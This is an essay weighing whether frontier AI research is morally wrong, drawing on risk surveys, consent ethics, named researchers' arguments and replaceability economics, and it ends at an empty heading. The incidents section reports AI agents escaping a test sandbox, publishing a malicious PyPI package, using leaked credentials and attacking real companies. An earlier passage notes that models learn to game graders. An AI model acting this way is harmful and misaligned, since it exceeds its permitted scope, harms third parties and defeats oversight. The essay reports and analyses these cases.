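# Is it wrong to work on frontier AI models, and what should a researcher who thinks so do?

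## What frontier AI researchers do, and why some call it wrong

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies build these models, and they employ thousands of people. Some of those people believe the technology could kill everyone, and a few of them, along with many outside critics, think it is immoral to help build it. Others share the fear but think the work is justified, or even that people with that fear should be the ones doing it. All of them spend their days writing code, reading graphs and arguing about experiments, and the dispute is over whether such ordinary work can be part of a serious wrong.

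As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the strongest publicly available models. Which other companies count as frontier developers is a matter of judgement. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a pledge under which researchers would walk out together, provisionally adds Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Because the definition is relative, a company can drop off the frontier without its models getting worse.

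### How the work divides

Pretraining comes first. The training program feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text and other data, has it repeatedly predict the next fragment, and adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the right prediction more likely. Researchers on a pretraining team choose the data and the network's design, and run small experiments to forecast which choices will work well in a large, very expensive run.

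Reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained model. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a software bug, a grader (usually automatic) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Staff build the graders and the tasks, which they call environments. Much of current models' ability to work alone for hours comes from this stage, but it also produces some bad habits, because a model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task. Infrastructure engineers keep huge numbers of chips working together, and any efficiency they gain allows more training for the same money. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and infrastructure make up most of what people in the field call capabilities work, which is work that mainly makes models more able.

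Safety researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend, or to detect when they don't. They train models not to deceive, examine the inside of networks to find what produces an answer, and write monitors that check a model's actions. Evaluation staff measure what a new model can do and how it misbehaves, ideally before release. For example, they test whether it can break into a computer or would help someone make a pathogen. Policy staff write the company's safety rules, deal with governments, and lobby on legislation.

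Safety work and capabilities work overlap. In 2026, for instance, Anthropic found that adding alignment tasks to reinforcement learning made its models less prone to misread evidence in ways that favoured continuing a task. This safety work used the methods of capabilities work, and it produces a model that customers can trust with more tasks. People in the field disagree about whether safety work speeds up capabilities on balance, which matters to anyone who thinks that only capabilities jobs are wrong.

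### Why the question is live

Leaders of frontier AI companies have said for years that the technology might be catastrophic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 10 to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human ...". Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to halt the race to build superintelligence, collects these and similar remarks.

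In September 2026 employees spoke more bluntly. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote that concern increases with seniority. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models from human feedback, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). All four are safety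 researchers, and people tend to go into safety because they are already worried.

Others share a milder form of this worry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed in July, warns of a real risk that capabilities will outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. A person can sign it and still see nothing wrong with frontier work, as long as someone develops those tools.

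On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Thompson's *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages about what they were doing. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests and reported three break-ins on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth, from January, turned up in August.

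In all four Anthropic cases, an outside partner had built an exercise in which the model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret string. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address, and when that failed it found a free disposable email service. It then opened an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a real security vendor's database. In a separate case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but it assumed that the exercise covered the company because the fictional target had the same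 name, and attacked. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its surroundings were real, although it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, since the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It later retracted much of that account. Its researchers edited the evidence to make the setting look more real, then restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the record. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no goals beyond the assigned task, no concealment and no coordination between copies of the model. Anthropic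 was assessing its own product, and METR, an independent evaluator, has an agreement to investigate.

How much any of this bears on extinction is debatable. Someone had told the models to attack something, someone else had misconfigured the network, and the usual safeguards were off. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems unable to make humanity lose control; for that, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. It should trouble a researcher most that Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning that its models would behave this badly. The next models will be more capable.

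Development has continued regardless. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and both companies paused some training while they investigated. But Nolan reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Marks says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The US Treasury Secretary similarly argues that America cannot pause because China won't.

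### How likely researchers think extinction is

Named insiders chose to speak, so their estimates are weak evidence of what the profession thinks. The standard figures for the profession come from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that polls researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) still used them as its human benchmark. AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered, the median was 5%, the same as in 2022, and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is three times the median, which suggests that a minority gave very high numbers, and such a wide range of answers is hard to call an expert consensus.

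AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four variants of the question gave similar answers, with medians of 5% for three and 10% for the other. This suggests that the wording didn't produce the result, but who chose to answer may still have skewed it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was among about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined, objecting that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others declined for the same reason, the median is too high.

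*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, which included an open question about what worried them most. Existential threat was not the typical answer, according to the team's summary for Responsible AI UK. In the survey, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw them as about equal and 9% saw more risks. Tech Brew (2025), which reported these figures, cautioned that the fieldwork dates from the summer of 2024, before reasoning models.

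These results conflict less than they seem to. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, think the benefits outweigh that risk, and still name misinformation when asked for a single worry. Opinion may also have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

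One forecast bears directly on capabilities work, because speed is what that work adds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters made a global AI catastrophe about five times as likely in a world of rapid progress as in one of slow progress. (A conditional forecast like this does not establish that the speed itself would be the cause.)

None of these numbers rests on a tested model of how extinction would happen, so it seems fair to complain that people are reporting a gut feeling. But the moral question remains even if the numbers are far too high. If the true chance of extinction is one in a thousand, fifty times smaller than the survey median, the expected toll among the roughly eight billion people alive is still eight million deaths. That figure is for everyone's work on AI taken together, and it isn't an estimate of the harm any one engineer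 does.

### Three questions, and some terms for arguing about them

People who argue about frontier work often treat three separate questions as one. Is it wrong for the industry to build these models now, at this speed? Is it wrong for a particular person to take part? And is that person to blame for doing so?

A bus company that sends out buses with worn brakes is doing wrong, but its mechanic isn't necessarily doing wrong too. She may be replacing brakes as fast as the managers allow, and the passengers would be worse off without her. If she certifies a dangerous bus because a manager has faked the inspection record, she was wrong to certify it, but hardly anyone would blame her. Philosophers distinguish a justification, which claims that the act was not wrong, from an excuse, which admits the wrong but denies some or all of the blame. People use "someone else would do it" as both, and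 seldom say which they mean.

An engineer who speeds up training at an AI company may be doing wrong but deserve little blame, if they looked honestly at the evidence and found the danger negligible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can't plead ignorance, and so needs a justification for doing the work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic while believing that technology like Anthropic's had a serious chance of destroying humanity's future.

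Three ideas do most of the work in these arguments, and the bus garage will serve for all of them.

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their outcomes. A consequentialist mechanic compares what happens if she certifies the bus with what happens if she refuses. If a colleague would certify it five minutes later, her refusal may hardly matter.

A deontological constraint is a moral limit that holds even when crossing it would lead to a better outcome. Under such a constraint, the mechanic may not sign a false certificate, even if refusing means a more careless colleague takes over the garage. Many who accept constraints let them give way when enough is at stake. This makes constraints hard to rely on in the dispute over frontier AI, because both sides think everything is at stake.

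Complicity is responsibility for a wrong that comes from knowingly taking part in it or assisting it, even if one's own contribution makes little difference. A man who fuels a bus knowing that its brakes are faulty helps to send it out, even though he didn't certify it as safe and it would have gone out without him.

Each idea implies a different answer about which jobs at a frontier company are wrong. A consequentialist judges a job by its effects, so a skilled lobbyist against regulation could do more harm than a mediocre pretraining engineer. A constraint against exposing people to a risk of death without their consent applies most strongly to whoever builds the dangerous system, and less strongly to the evaluator who tests it. Complicity covers more people than either, and can include an infrastructure engineer whose improvement comes to a fraction of a percent, or a safety researcher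 whose reputation helps the company recruit, even if neither has made the models appreciably more dangerous.

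## The case that the work is wrong, and the case that it is justified

Some critics of frontier work think it leaves the world worse off. Others think the companies have no right to risk other people's lives, even if a good outcome is likely. Coxon combined the two complaints in his resignation statement, quoted by Nolan, which said AI companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he also called on other staff to rethink their work. An answer to one complaint may not answer the other, so it helps to state them separately.

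In the first version, the work is wrong because it raises the expected harm to the world:

1. Building ever more capable models at the present pace has a substantial chance of ending in catastrophe, up to human extinction.
2. Frontier work raises that chance, chiefly by bringing dangerous models sooner and leaving less time to learn how to make them safe.
3. The benefits of the work don't make up for the added danger.
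4. It is wrong to do work that one can expect to leave the world worse off, at least for people who have other ways to earn a living.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines is expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity.

In the second version, the work is wrong because of what it does to people who never agreed to it:

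1. Frontier companies expose everyone alive to a grave risk of death.
2. Almost none of those people have agreed to bear it.
3. Exposing people to a grave risk of death without their agreement is wrong, even if they can expect to gain on balance.
4. Anyone who knowingly helps to do this shares in the wrong.

A researcher can answer the objection about expected harm by showing that the benefits are large enough, but this doesn't answer the objection about consent, which concerns who made the decision.

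### Is the danger real?

Both versions assume a serious chance of catastrophe. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models (those whose weights anyone can download), rejects that assumption. Two days after Coxon resigned, Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that complete extinction is so unlikely it isn't worth discussing. He does think people should debate the chance of AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or biological risks.

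Lambert mainly disputes recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will do more and more of the research behind its own successors until humans can no longer control its progress. He expects "lossy self-improvement" instead. Models are superhuman at some tasks, such as mathematics, but still poor at others that require intuition and creativity. He therefore argues that automated research will bring quick gains where models are already strong without fixing their other weaknesses, and that people will remain a bottleneck in building models and allocating resources. He adds that many insiders bet on deep learning early and were repeatedly right, but that this doesn't make their next forecast right. He also says that the colleagues around them operate with "a religious energy".

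That last point is a fair reason to distrust insiders' numbers, but it isn't evidence that the true number is close to zero. The argument about lossy improvement applies only to sudden runaway improvement. Slower progress could still produce models that nobody can control, though there would be more warning.

A reader commented under the essay that the Hugging Face break-in happened without any self-improvement. Lambert finds some comfort in that incident because the agents were, roughly, trying to do the task they had been given. The reader answered that people will sooner or later give models malicious or badly specified instructions, and that a model that pursues those relentlessly is dangerous too. The reader's argument seems stronger, though there is a large gap between a break-in and extinction.

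Lambert also says that nobody has proved that self-improvement leads to the dangers people forecast. That is true, but critics may not need proof. Scientists usually worry more about accepting a false claim than about missing a true one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why practical decisions can call for the reverse. If engineers suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine, it is better to delay the flight over a false alarm than to take off with the defect. How far this applies to AI depends on what people would lose from a delay.

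A better argument for the danger than survey figures is that nobody has a good method for making superintelligence safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic has no plan yet. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), says he spent a good part of a year writing up the most promising plan he could find. It amounts to getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that controlling a superintelligence doesn't require rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, people would have to rely on weaker AIs to make those advances very quickly, even though they couldn't fully check the AIs' work and the AIs might be working against them. They also couldn't learn from a critical failure by trying again.

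None of this gives a probability. It does explain why somebody who has studied the problem closely might have a high one.

Someone who agrees with Lambert could still make a smaller objection to the work. Lambert thinks the companies don't watch their models closely enough, notes that OpenAI sometimes took weeks to learn of its agents' hacks, and doubts that companies will stay cautious under pressure to grow revenue. But if the worst realistic outcome is a bad cyberattack, the benefits can outweigh it much more easily.

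### Does the work add to it?

Several software engineers have asked Joe Rogero, a critic of frontier AI companies, for career advice, and he always tells them not to work at one. He argues that a frontier company's main output is research that hastens superhuman machines, and that no company is on track to solve the hard problems of alignment (getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend). He expects that signing up to help would be "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make".

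Engineers often reply that they would only do safety work. Rogero objects to the safety work itself. He claims that the vast majority of it at these companies enables or excuses further scaling, which means training ever larger models, and doesn't address the hard problems. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, and companies used it to make chatbots they could sell. Another is scalable oversight, the use of AI to help supervise stronger AI, which relies on building systems as good as human researchers while alignment remains unsolved. Developers can even use a test for dangerous abilities as a target for improving their models.

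These examples are good evidence that safety results feed into capabilities, but weaker evidence for Rogero's claim about "the vast majority", since he offers no count. Safety work that enables more scaling may still reduce risk overall. Rogero's main objection is that current safety methods suit today's models but will fail on a model smarter than the people supervising it. If he is right, most company safety work does little good when it matters most.

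Rogero would rather people worked in policy and technical governance, or at independent research groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Companies can also use those groups' published findings, so his worry that safety results will help advance capabilities still applies. But an independent researcher doesn't lend a company their reputation, and no company contract stops them from publishing. Much of his case is about the employer. He thinks pressure inside a company distorts what people believe and which projects they choose. He also thinks no newcomer could steer a company, since they would have to gain influence without being won over, push against the company's financial interests and then survive the backlash.

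The careers organisation 80,000 Hours shares a lot of this worry but reaches a milder conclusion. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially rewritten in August 2024) endorses a rule of thumb against work that mainly speeds progress towards transformative AI while nobody knows how to build it safely. But it doesn't treat the rule as decisive. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it also speeds up the field, and admits that people disagree sharply about which research has reduced risk overall.

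Slowing AI research can also be dangerous. If research slows while the world keeps making chips, later developers will have far more computing power to apply at once. With this "hardware overhang", progress could be more abrupt. OpenAI has used a similar argument to defend moving quickly. But as 80,000 Hours points out, Sam Altman's pursuit of huge computing ventures undermines that argument, because those ventures add to the stock of chips. The risk of an overhang matters when deciding how to slow down, but it is a poor reason for any particular engineer to join a pretraining team.

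### Could the benefits outweigh it?

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the boldest case for the benefits. Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people afraid of the technology, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive is going to die, mostly of ageing and disease, and a superintelligence might cure both. He takes a person-affecting stance, which here means he counts only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

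In the simplest form of the argument, *p* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, *L* is the years an average person has left without it, and *M* is the years they would have if it went well. Launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *p*) × *M* is greater than *L*, or equivalently when *p* is less than 1 − *L*/*M*. If people have 40 years left and could have 1,400, the limit on *p* is about 97%. Bostrom gets the same figure from his own simplest model, but warns against reading it as an acceptable level of risk. The model leaves out how gains and losses are distributed among people, and counts a thousandth extra year as worth as much as the first.

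The formula also compares launching now with never launching, but a researcher who takes or refuses a job affects, at most, how soon superintelligence arrives. The better comparison is between launching this year and launching next year. Roughly 60 million people die each year, out of about eight billion. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would have saved all of them. A year's delay would then mean the deaths of about 0.75% of the people alive, and it would be worthwhile if the extra year of safety work cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would need the extra year to bring it below 9.25%.

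The central question is whether a year's delay would help that much, and nobody has measured it. Carlsmith thinks that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better if superintelligence came at least a few years later. In Bostrom's models, the best course is often to move quickly to high capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. That falls short of supporting the present race, in which no company can count on the others to pause with it.

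People who give weight to future generations will find extinction far worse than it appears in these sums. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue the person-affecting stance is correct, and offered it as one part of a more complicated view. This did not reassure the mathematician Olle Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead* calls the acceleration that Bostrom's paper supports abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is one of the existing people on whose behalf Bostrom is calculating. He is 58 and thinks AI may kill him before he reaches 65.

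More ordinary benefits, such as better drugs and faster growth, are more plausible but harder to attribute to frontier work. A hospital that could do more with the models already on sale doesn't need a more capable one to start. Only the extra gains from pushing the frontier now count in favour of a pretraining job. Carlsmith accepts that humanity will eventually need advanced AI, or something equally capable, to come near its full potential, but still thinks that medical and economic gains don't currently justify building superintelligence. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts even the long-run value of general intelligence, since horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as humans without it. But how long a species survives is a poor measure of whether its members' lives are worth having.

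### Does it matter that nobody asked?

Even if Bostrom is right and the operation is a good bet, a surgeon may not perform it on a patient who hasn't agreed. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) starts from the position that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, one that holds unless something weightier overrides it. Even a person who is unharmed can complain that someone with more power made a decision about her safety without telling her.

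Taken strictly, such a right would forbid nearly everything, even making toast, which slightly raises the chance that a neighbour dies in a fire. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways out, which are to set a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights, or to let people impose risks but require them to compensate others. The paper argues that both have serious practical problems, and that the right seems untenable unless someone can say where the threshold lies.

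*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to define acceptable risk for frontier systems as an unsolved question. But no plausible threshold would allow a 10% chance of killing everyone, or even a 1% chance, so anyone who puts the risk from AI as a whole that high can judge it unacceptable without knowing the exact threshold. The missing threshold is a real problem for sceptics who put the danger near zero, and for an individual engineer whose own contribution to the risk may be tiny.

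Nobody could be compensated for extinction, because nobody would be left. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it can be wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what anyone could realistically repair. Extinction is the clearest example of such harm. But nobody can repair a pedestrian's death either, and most people think driving is permissible, so a principle like this must also consider how likely or how large the harm is.

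*Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) distinguishes two senses of "risky". The first concerns how probable harm is. The second concerns what is normal, and an act is risky in this sense, roughly, if it could cause harm without anything strange happening. Making toast is not, because it could kill a neighbour only through a freakish chain of events. If Carlsmith is right that a good outcome needs luck, or remarkable help from AIs that nobody can fully check, then a catastrophe would need no freak event, and building superintelligence is risky in both senses. Lambert would presumably say that only extinction would need freak events.

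A real right can still be overridden. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, holds that nobody may expose others to relevant harm "without sufficient reasons", and that everyone may, within limits, do things that put others at risk. Driving easily meets this standard, since most people both impose the risk and benefit from it. Frontier AI work divides risk and benefit less evenly. A few thousand people impose the risk on eight billion, and although they would die in a catastrophe too, they also receive the salaries and shares.

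*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that social contract theories of morality would extend their usual test, consent among everyone involved, to cases of risk. If that means actual consent, any one of eight billion people could veto almost any project. If it means hypothetical consent, the question becomes what reasonable people would accept, and Bostrom's surgery comparison works best as an answer to that question. But doctors rely on hypothetical consent for unconscious patients because they can't ask them, and humanity can be asked.

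Laws passed by elected governments are the closest thing to asking people whether they accept the risk. If a legislature understood the risk and licensed the work anyway, the charge would be much weaker, at least with respect to its own citizens. A customer who pays for a chatbot's help with spreadsheets hasn't accepted a chance of being killed by its successor, and can't accept that chance for anyone else.

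The charge about consent therefore seems to hold against the companies, if the danger is anywhere near what their own staff say it is. It is less clear that every employee is also doing wrong. The man who fuels the faulty bus is, but it would be strange to accuse the mechanic trying to fix its brakes.

### Joining anyway

Carlsmith accepts most of the case that the work is wrong. He puts the chance of catastrophe in double digits, and says that everyone who works at Anthropic should face the serious chance that the company plays an important part in it. He thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

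From there, he justifies a job at Anthropic by separating three questions. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to build superintelligence on present knowledge, but that this doesn't mean Anthropic should shut down while its rivals carry on. A frontier company is unusually well placed to study alarming behaviour in the newest models, set good industry practices and support regulation, and he thinks this work outweighs Anthropic's contribution to the race. He isn't very confident of this. The present landscape seems worse to him without Anthropic, but he adds that a fair comparison has to include whatever its staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of counting on good deeds that would cost the company a lot of money.

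Finally, he thinks his own job could be worth doing even if Anthropic does more harm than good. He joined to help write the document that sets out how Claude, Anthropic's model, should think and behave. He concedes that most of the danger from misaligned AI probably comes from models that don't follow such a document, however well written it is.

One commenter said that Carlsmith's essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another replied, more accurately, that he weighs the objections and the responses differently. One can consistently think that everyone ought to stop building frontier AI and that, until they do, somebody should try to make it less dangerous. Carlsmith's argument is weaker on complicity. He agrees that the company imposes a risk it has no business imposing, so he needs to explain why his part in it isn't complicity. He names safety researchers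 at Anthropic, including Hubinger, whose work seems to him both beneficial and permissible, and largely relies on that intuition, with some remarks on decision theory in the footnotes. The intuition is plausible for someone whose work reduces the risk, but it doesn't extend to a pretraining engineer.

Holden Karnofsky offers that engineer more support. He scored humanity's handling of AI at close to 0 out of 10, but still thinks a safety-minded company should try to compete at the frontier, because some ways of reducing risk are open only to a company that does. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large AI safety funder where Carlsmith also used to work, and joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, and told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he is "not exactly a neutral party".

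Such a company can invent safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can attract staff by being responsible, so that rivals have to become more responsible to keep theirs. It can also tell the world what the most powerful models do, since it has them. Karnofsky bases the idea of spreading safety measures on the campaign that got food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Open Philanthropy funded that campaign, and he considers it the funder's most successful programme, with perhaps half or more of the pledges kept.

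If this argument is right, it also justifies the work of pretraining staff, since the company would fall behind and lose its influence without them. But this holds only if the company actually puts safety first, and the same reasoning implies that doing the same job at a careless company is wrong.

There is some evidence that companies copy each other's safety policies. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within about a year. But each company can rewrite its own rules, and Carlsmith mentions critics who say that Anthropic later weakened its commitments. He thinks the changes may have been reasonable, but takes the episode as a sign of how little one can rely on voluntary policies.

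Karnofsky also rejects the complaint that Anthropic is behaving like someone who litters because everyone else does. He agrees that racing would be wrong if every company wanted to slow down and sped up only because of the others. But he thinks too many companies don't believe in the danger, or don't mind it. If everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off.

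Karnofsky said this in 2025, a year before staff at rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Support for slowing down seems to be stronger at Anthropic's rivals than he allowed, although signing a letter is much easier than slowing down. He also says that getting the risk low would take government policy and an end to the race. He argues for improving a bad situation from inside, and that argument gets weaker each year that the race speeds up and rivals adopt little from Anthropic.

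### Objections that don't depend on extinction

Some people object to frontier work for reasons that Lambert could accept. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent's greatest concern was AI's immediate effect on global security and social stability. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recognises a range of dangers in military uses of frontier AI but does not cover them.

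A researcher who thinks it is wrong to help build weapons, either at all or for a particular government, has a reason to refuse even if there is no chance that AI will cause extinction. This reason applies most clearly to people who work on military contracts. It applies to general research only if the company will predictably use the results for such weapons.

Job loss is a weaker charge. People who lose their jobs to AI didn't consent to that either, but most people accept that a new product may put existing companies out of business. Workers, unlike the dead, can also be compensated by governments for lost income. The charge gets stronger if the losses are very large and the companies lobby against compensation.

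### How the charge falls on different jobs

80,000 Hours thinks that most jobs at a frontier company, whether in research, sales, marketing, human resources or operations, mainly make the company more successful and bring transformative AI sooner. It advises people to avoid all these jobs unless they trust the company's leadership and structure enough to "feel awesome" about the company as a force for good. It makes an exception for jobs focused on catastrophic risk: safety research, some governance work, the design of release policies, and information security. Protecting a model's weights from theft probably does good even at an irresponsible company, unlike handling the company's publicity. Applicants for the recommended jobs should still be careful, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that they apply for a different job.

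Part of this advice is out of date. In 2024 it seemed reasonable to say that scaling up pretraining did the most to speed up progress and that post-training did less. But a post-training job today may well be in reinforcement learning, which is the most direct kind of capabilities work.

80,000 Hours' newer *What should you do next?* tells people at frontier companies that they have rare influence that may soon disappear. That is a reason for someone already inside to use their position, but a much weaker reason for someone outside to take a job there, particularly a junior one.

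People can't consent to a risk that nobody has measured, so an evaluator who tests models for dangerous capabilities and publishes honest results partly answers the complaint about consent. But a clean result can also give false comfort, as Anthropic's audits did before the break-ins. And an evaluator whose findings can never delay a release comes close to just signing off on a decision that has already been made.

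| Role | Does it raise expected harm? | Does it help impose a risk without consent? | What would justify it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Yes, if the danger is real. 80,000 Hours ranks scaling as the biggest contributor to speed. | Yes, directly, because the work creates the dangerous model. | Karnofsky's case must hold for this particular company, or the benefits of arriving sooner must exceed the added risk. Large benefits alone would not answer the complaint about consent. |
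| Alignment research | Disputed. Rogero thinks most of it enables scaling; 80,000 Hours guesses that much of it reduces risk on balance. | Only weakly. The researcher lends the company skill and reputation, but works to shrink the risk. | The methods must keep working on models smarter than today's, and other developers must be able to use them. |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Probably not, unless developers train models towards the tests or treat a pass as proof of safety. | Least of the four, if the public or a regulator learns the results. | Somebody must be able and willing to delay a release because of what the evaluator finds. |
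| Product engineering | Indirectly, through revenue and investment that pay for the next model. | Indirectly. The product itself may be harmless, but it funds the work that isn't. | The product must do real good, and the company must deserve the money and influence it brings. |

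## Estimating how much difference one researcher makes

When an engineer turns down a pretraining job, the company will look for somebody else to do the work. The effect of her refusal is therefore her marginal contribution, the difference between what happens if she does the work and what happens if she doesn't.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. Charity jobs attract plenty of applicants, so if she hadn't taken the post, someone slightly less effective would have, and would have saved perhaps nine. Her contribution is therefore one life a week. MacAskill warns in a footnote that real cases can be considerably more complex. One complication is that a vacancy doesn't always bring in a new person. The employer may leave it empty, or fill it with someone who would have been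 doing the same sort of work elsewhere. A more general version of his sum is:

marginal contribution = own output − *r* × replacement's output

Here *r* is the chance that the post goes to someone who would not otherwise have done such work. In MacAskill's example *r* is 1, so the charity worker's contribution is 10 − 9, or 1 life a week. If *r* were one half, it would be 10 − 4.5, or 5.5 lives a week.

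"Such work" has to mean frontier capabilities work in general, not work for one company. If OpenAI replaces the engineer with someone from Google DeepMind, the vacancy moves to Google DeepMind and the field is still one person short. An engineer can't infer that *r* is almost 1 from the hundreds of people who applied for her post, because many of them would otherwise have worked for a rival.

### Deriving the replacement rate

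80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many extra jobs come into being, on average, when one more person joins a labour market. The answer lies between zero and one, and depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, *S*, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when pay rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, *D*, is the percentage by which the number of people employers want falls when pay rises by 1%. (Economists usually give *D* a minus sign. Here both are positive.)

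Suppose *N* people do frontier work and one of them withdraws. Employers are a person short, so pay rises by some tiny fraction *x*. The higher pay attracts *N* × *S* × *x* people from other fields, and employers give up on *N* × *D* × *x* posts. Between them, these two responses have to close a gap of one person:

*N* × *S* × *x* + *N* × *D* × *x* = 1

So *x* is 1 / (*N* × (*S* + *D*)), and the newcomers' part of the gap, *N* × *S* × *x*, comes to:

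*r* = *S* / (*S* + *D*)

The rest, *D* / (*S* + *D*), is the fraction of a job that disappears. If the two elasticities are equal, each withdrawal removes half a job.

At one extreme, Britain trains a nearly fixed number of doctors each year, so a student who turns down a place passes it to the next applicant, and *r* is 1. At the other is what 80,000 Hours calls threshold hiring, where an employer takes everyone who clears a high bar and would happily take more. There *D* is enormous and *r* is close to zero, so almost nobody is hired in place of a person who stays away. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, thinks people who rely on replaceability forget this case and, even in an ordinary labour market, overstate how far others fill the gap.

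Top researchers at frontier companies probably resemble the second extreme, since a company that finds one is unlikely to turn them away for lack of an open position. A competent infrastructure engineer is somewhere in between. Any precise *r* for AI research would be a guess. 80,000 Hours found that economists know little about elasticities in single industries, and one of the few estimates it cites is a supply elasticity of 1.4 for teachers at individual Norwegian schools.

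### A worked example

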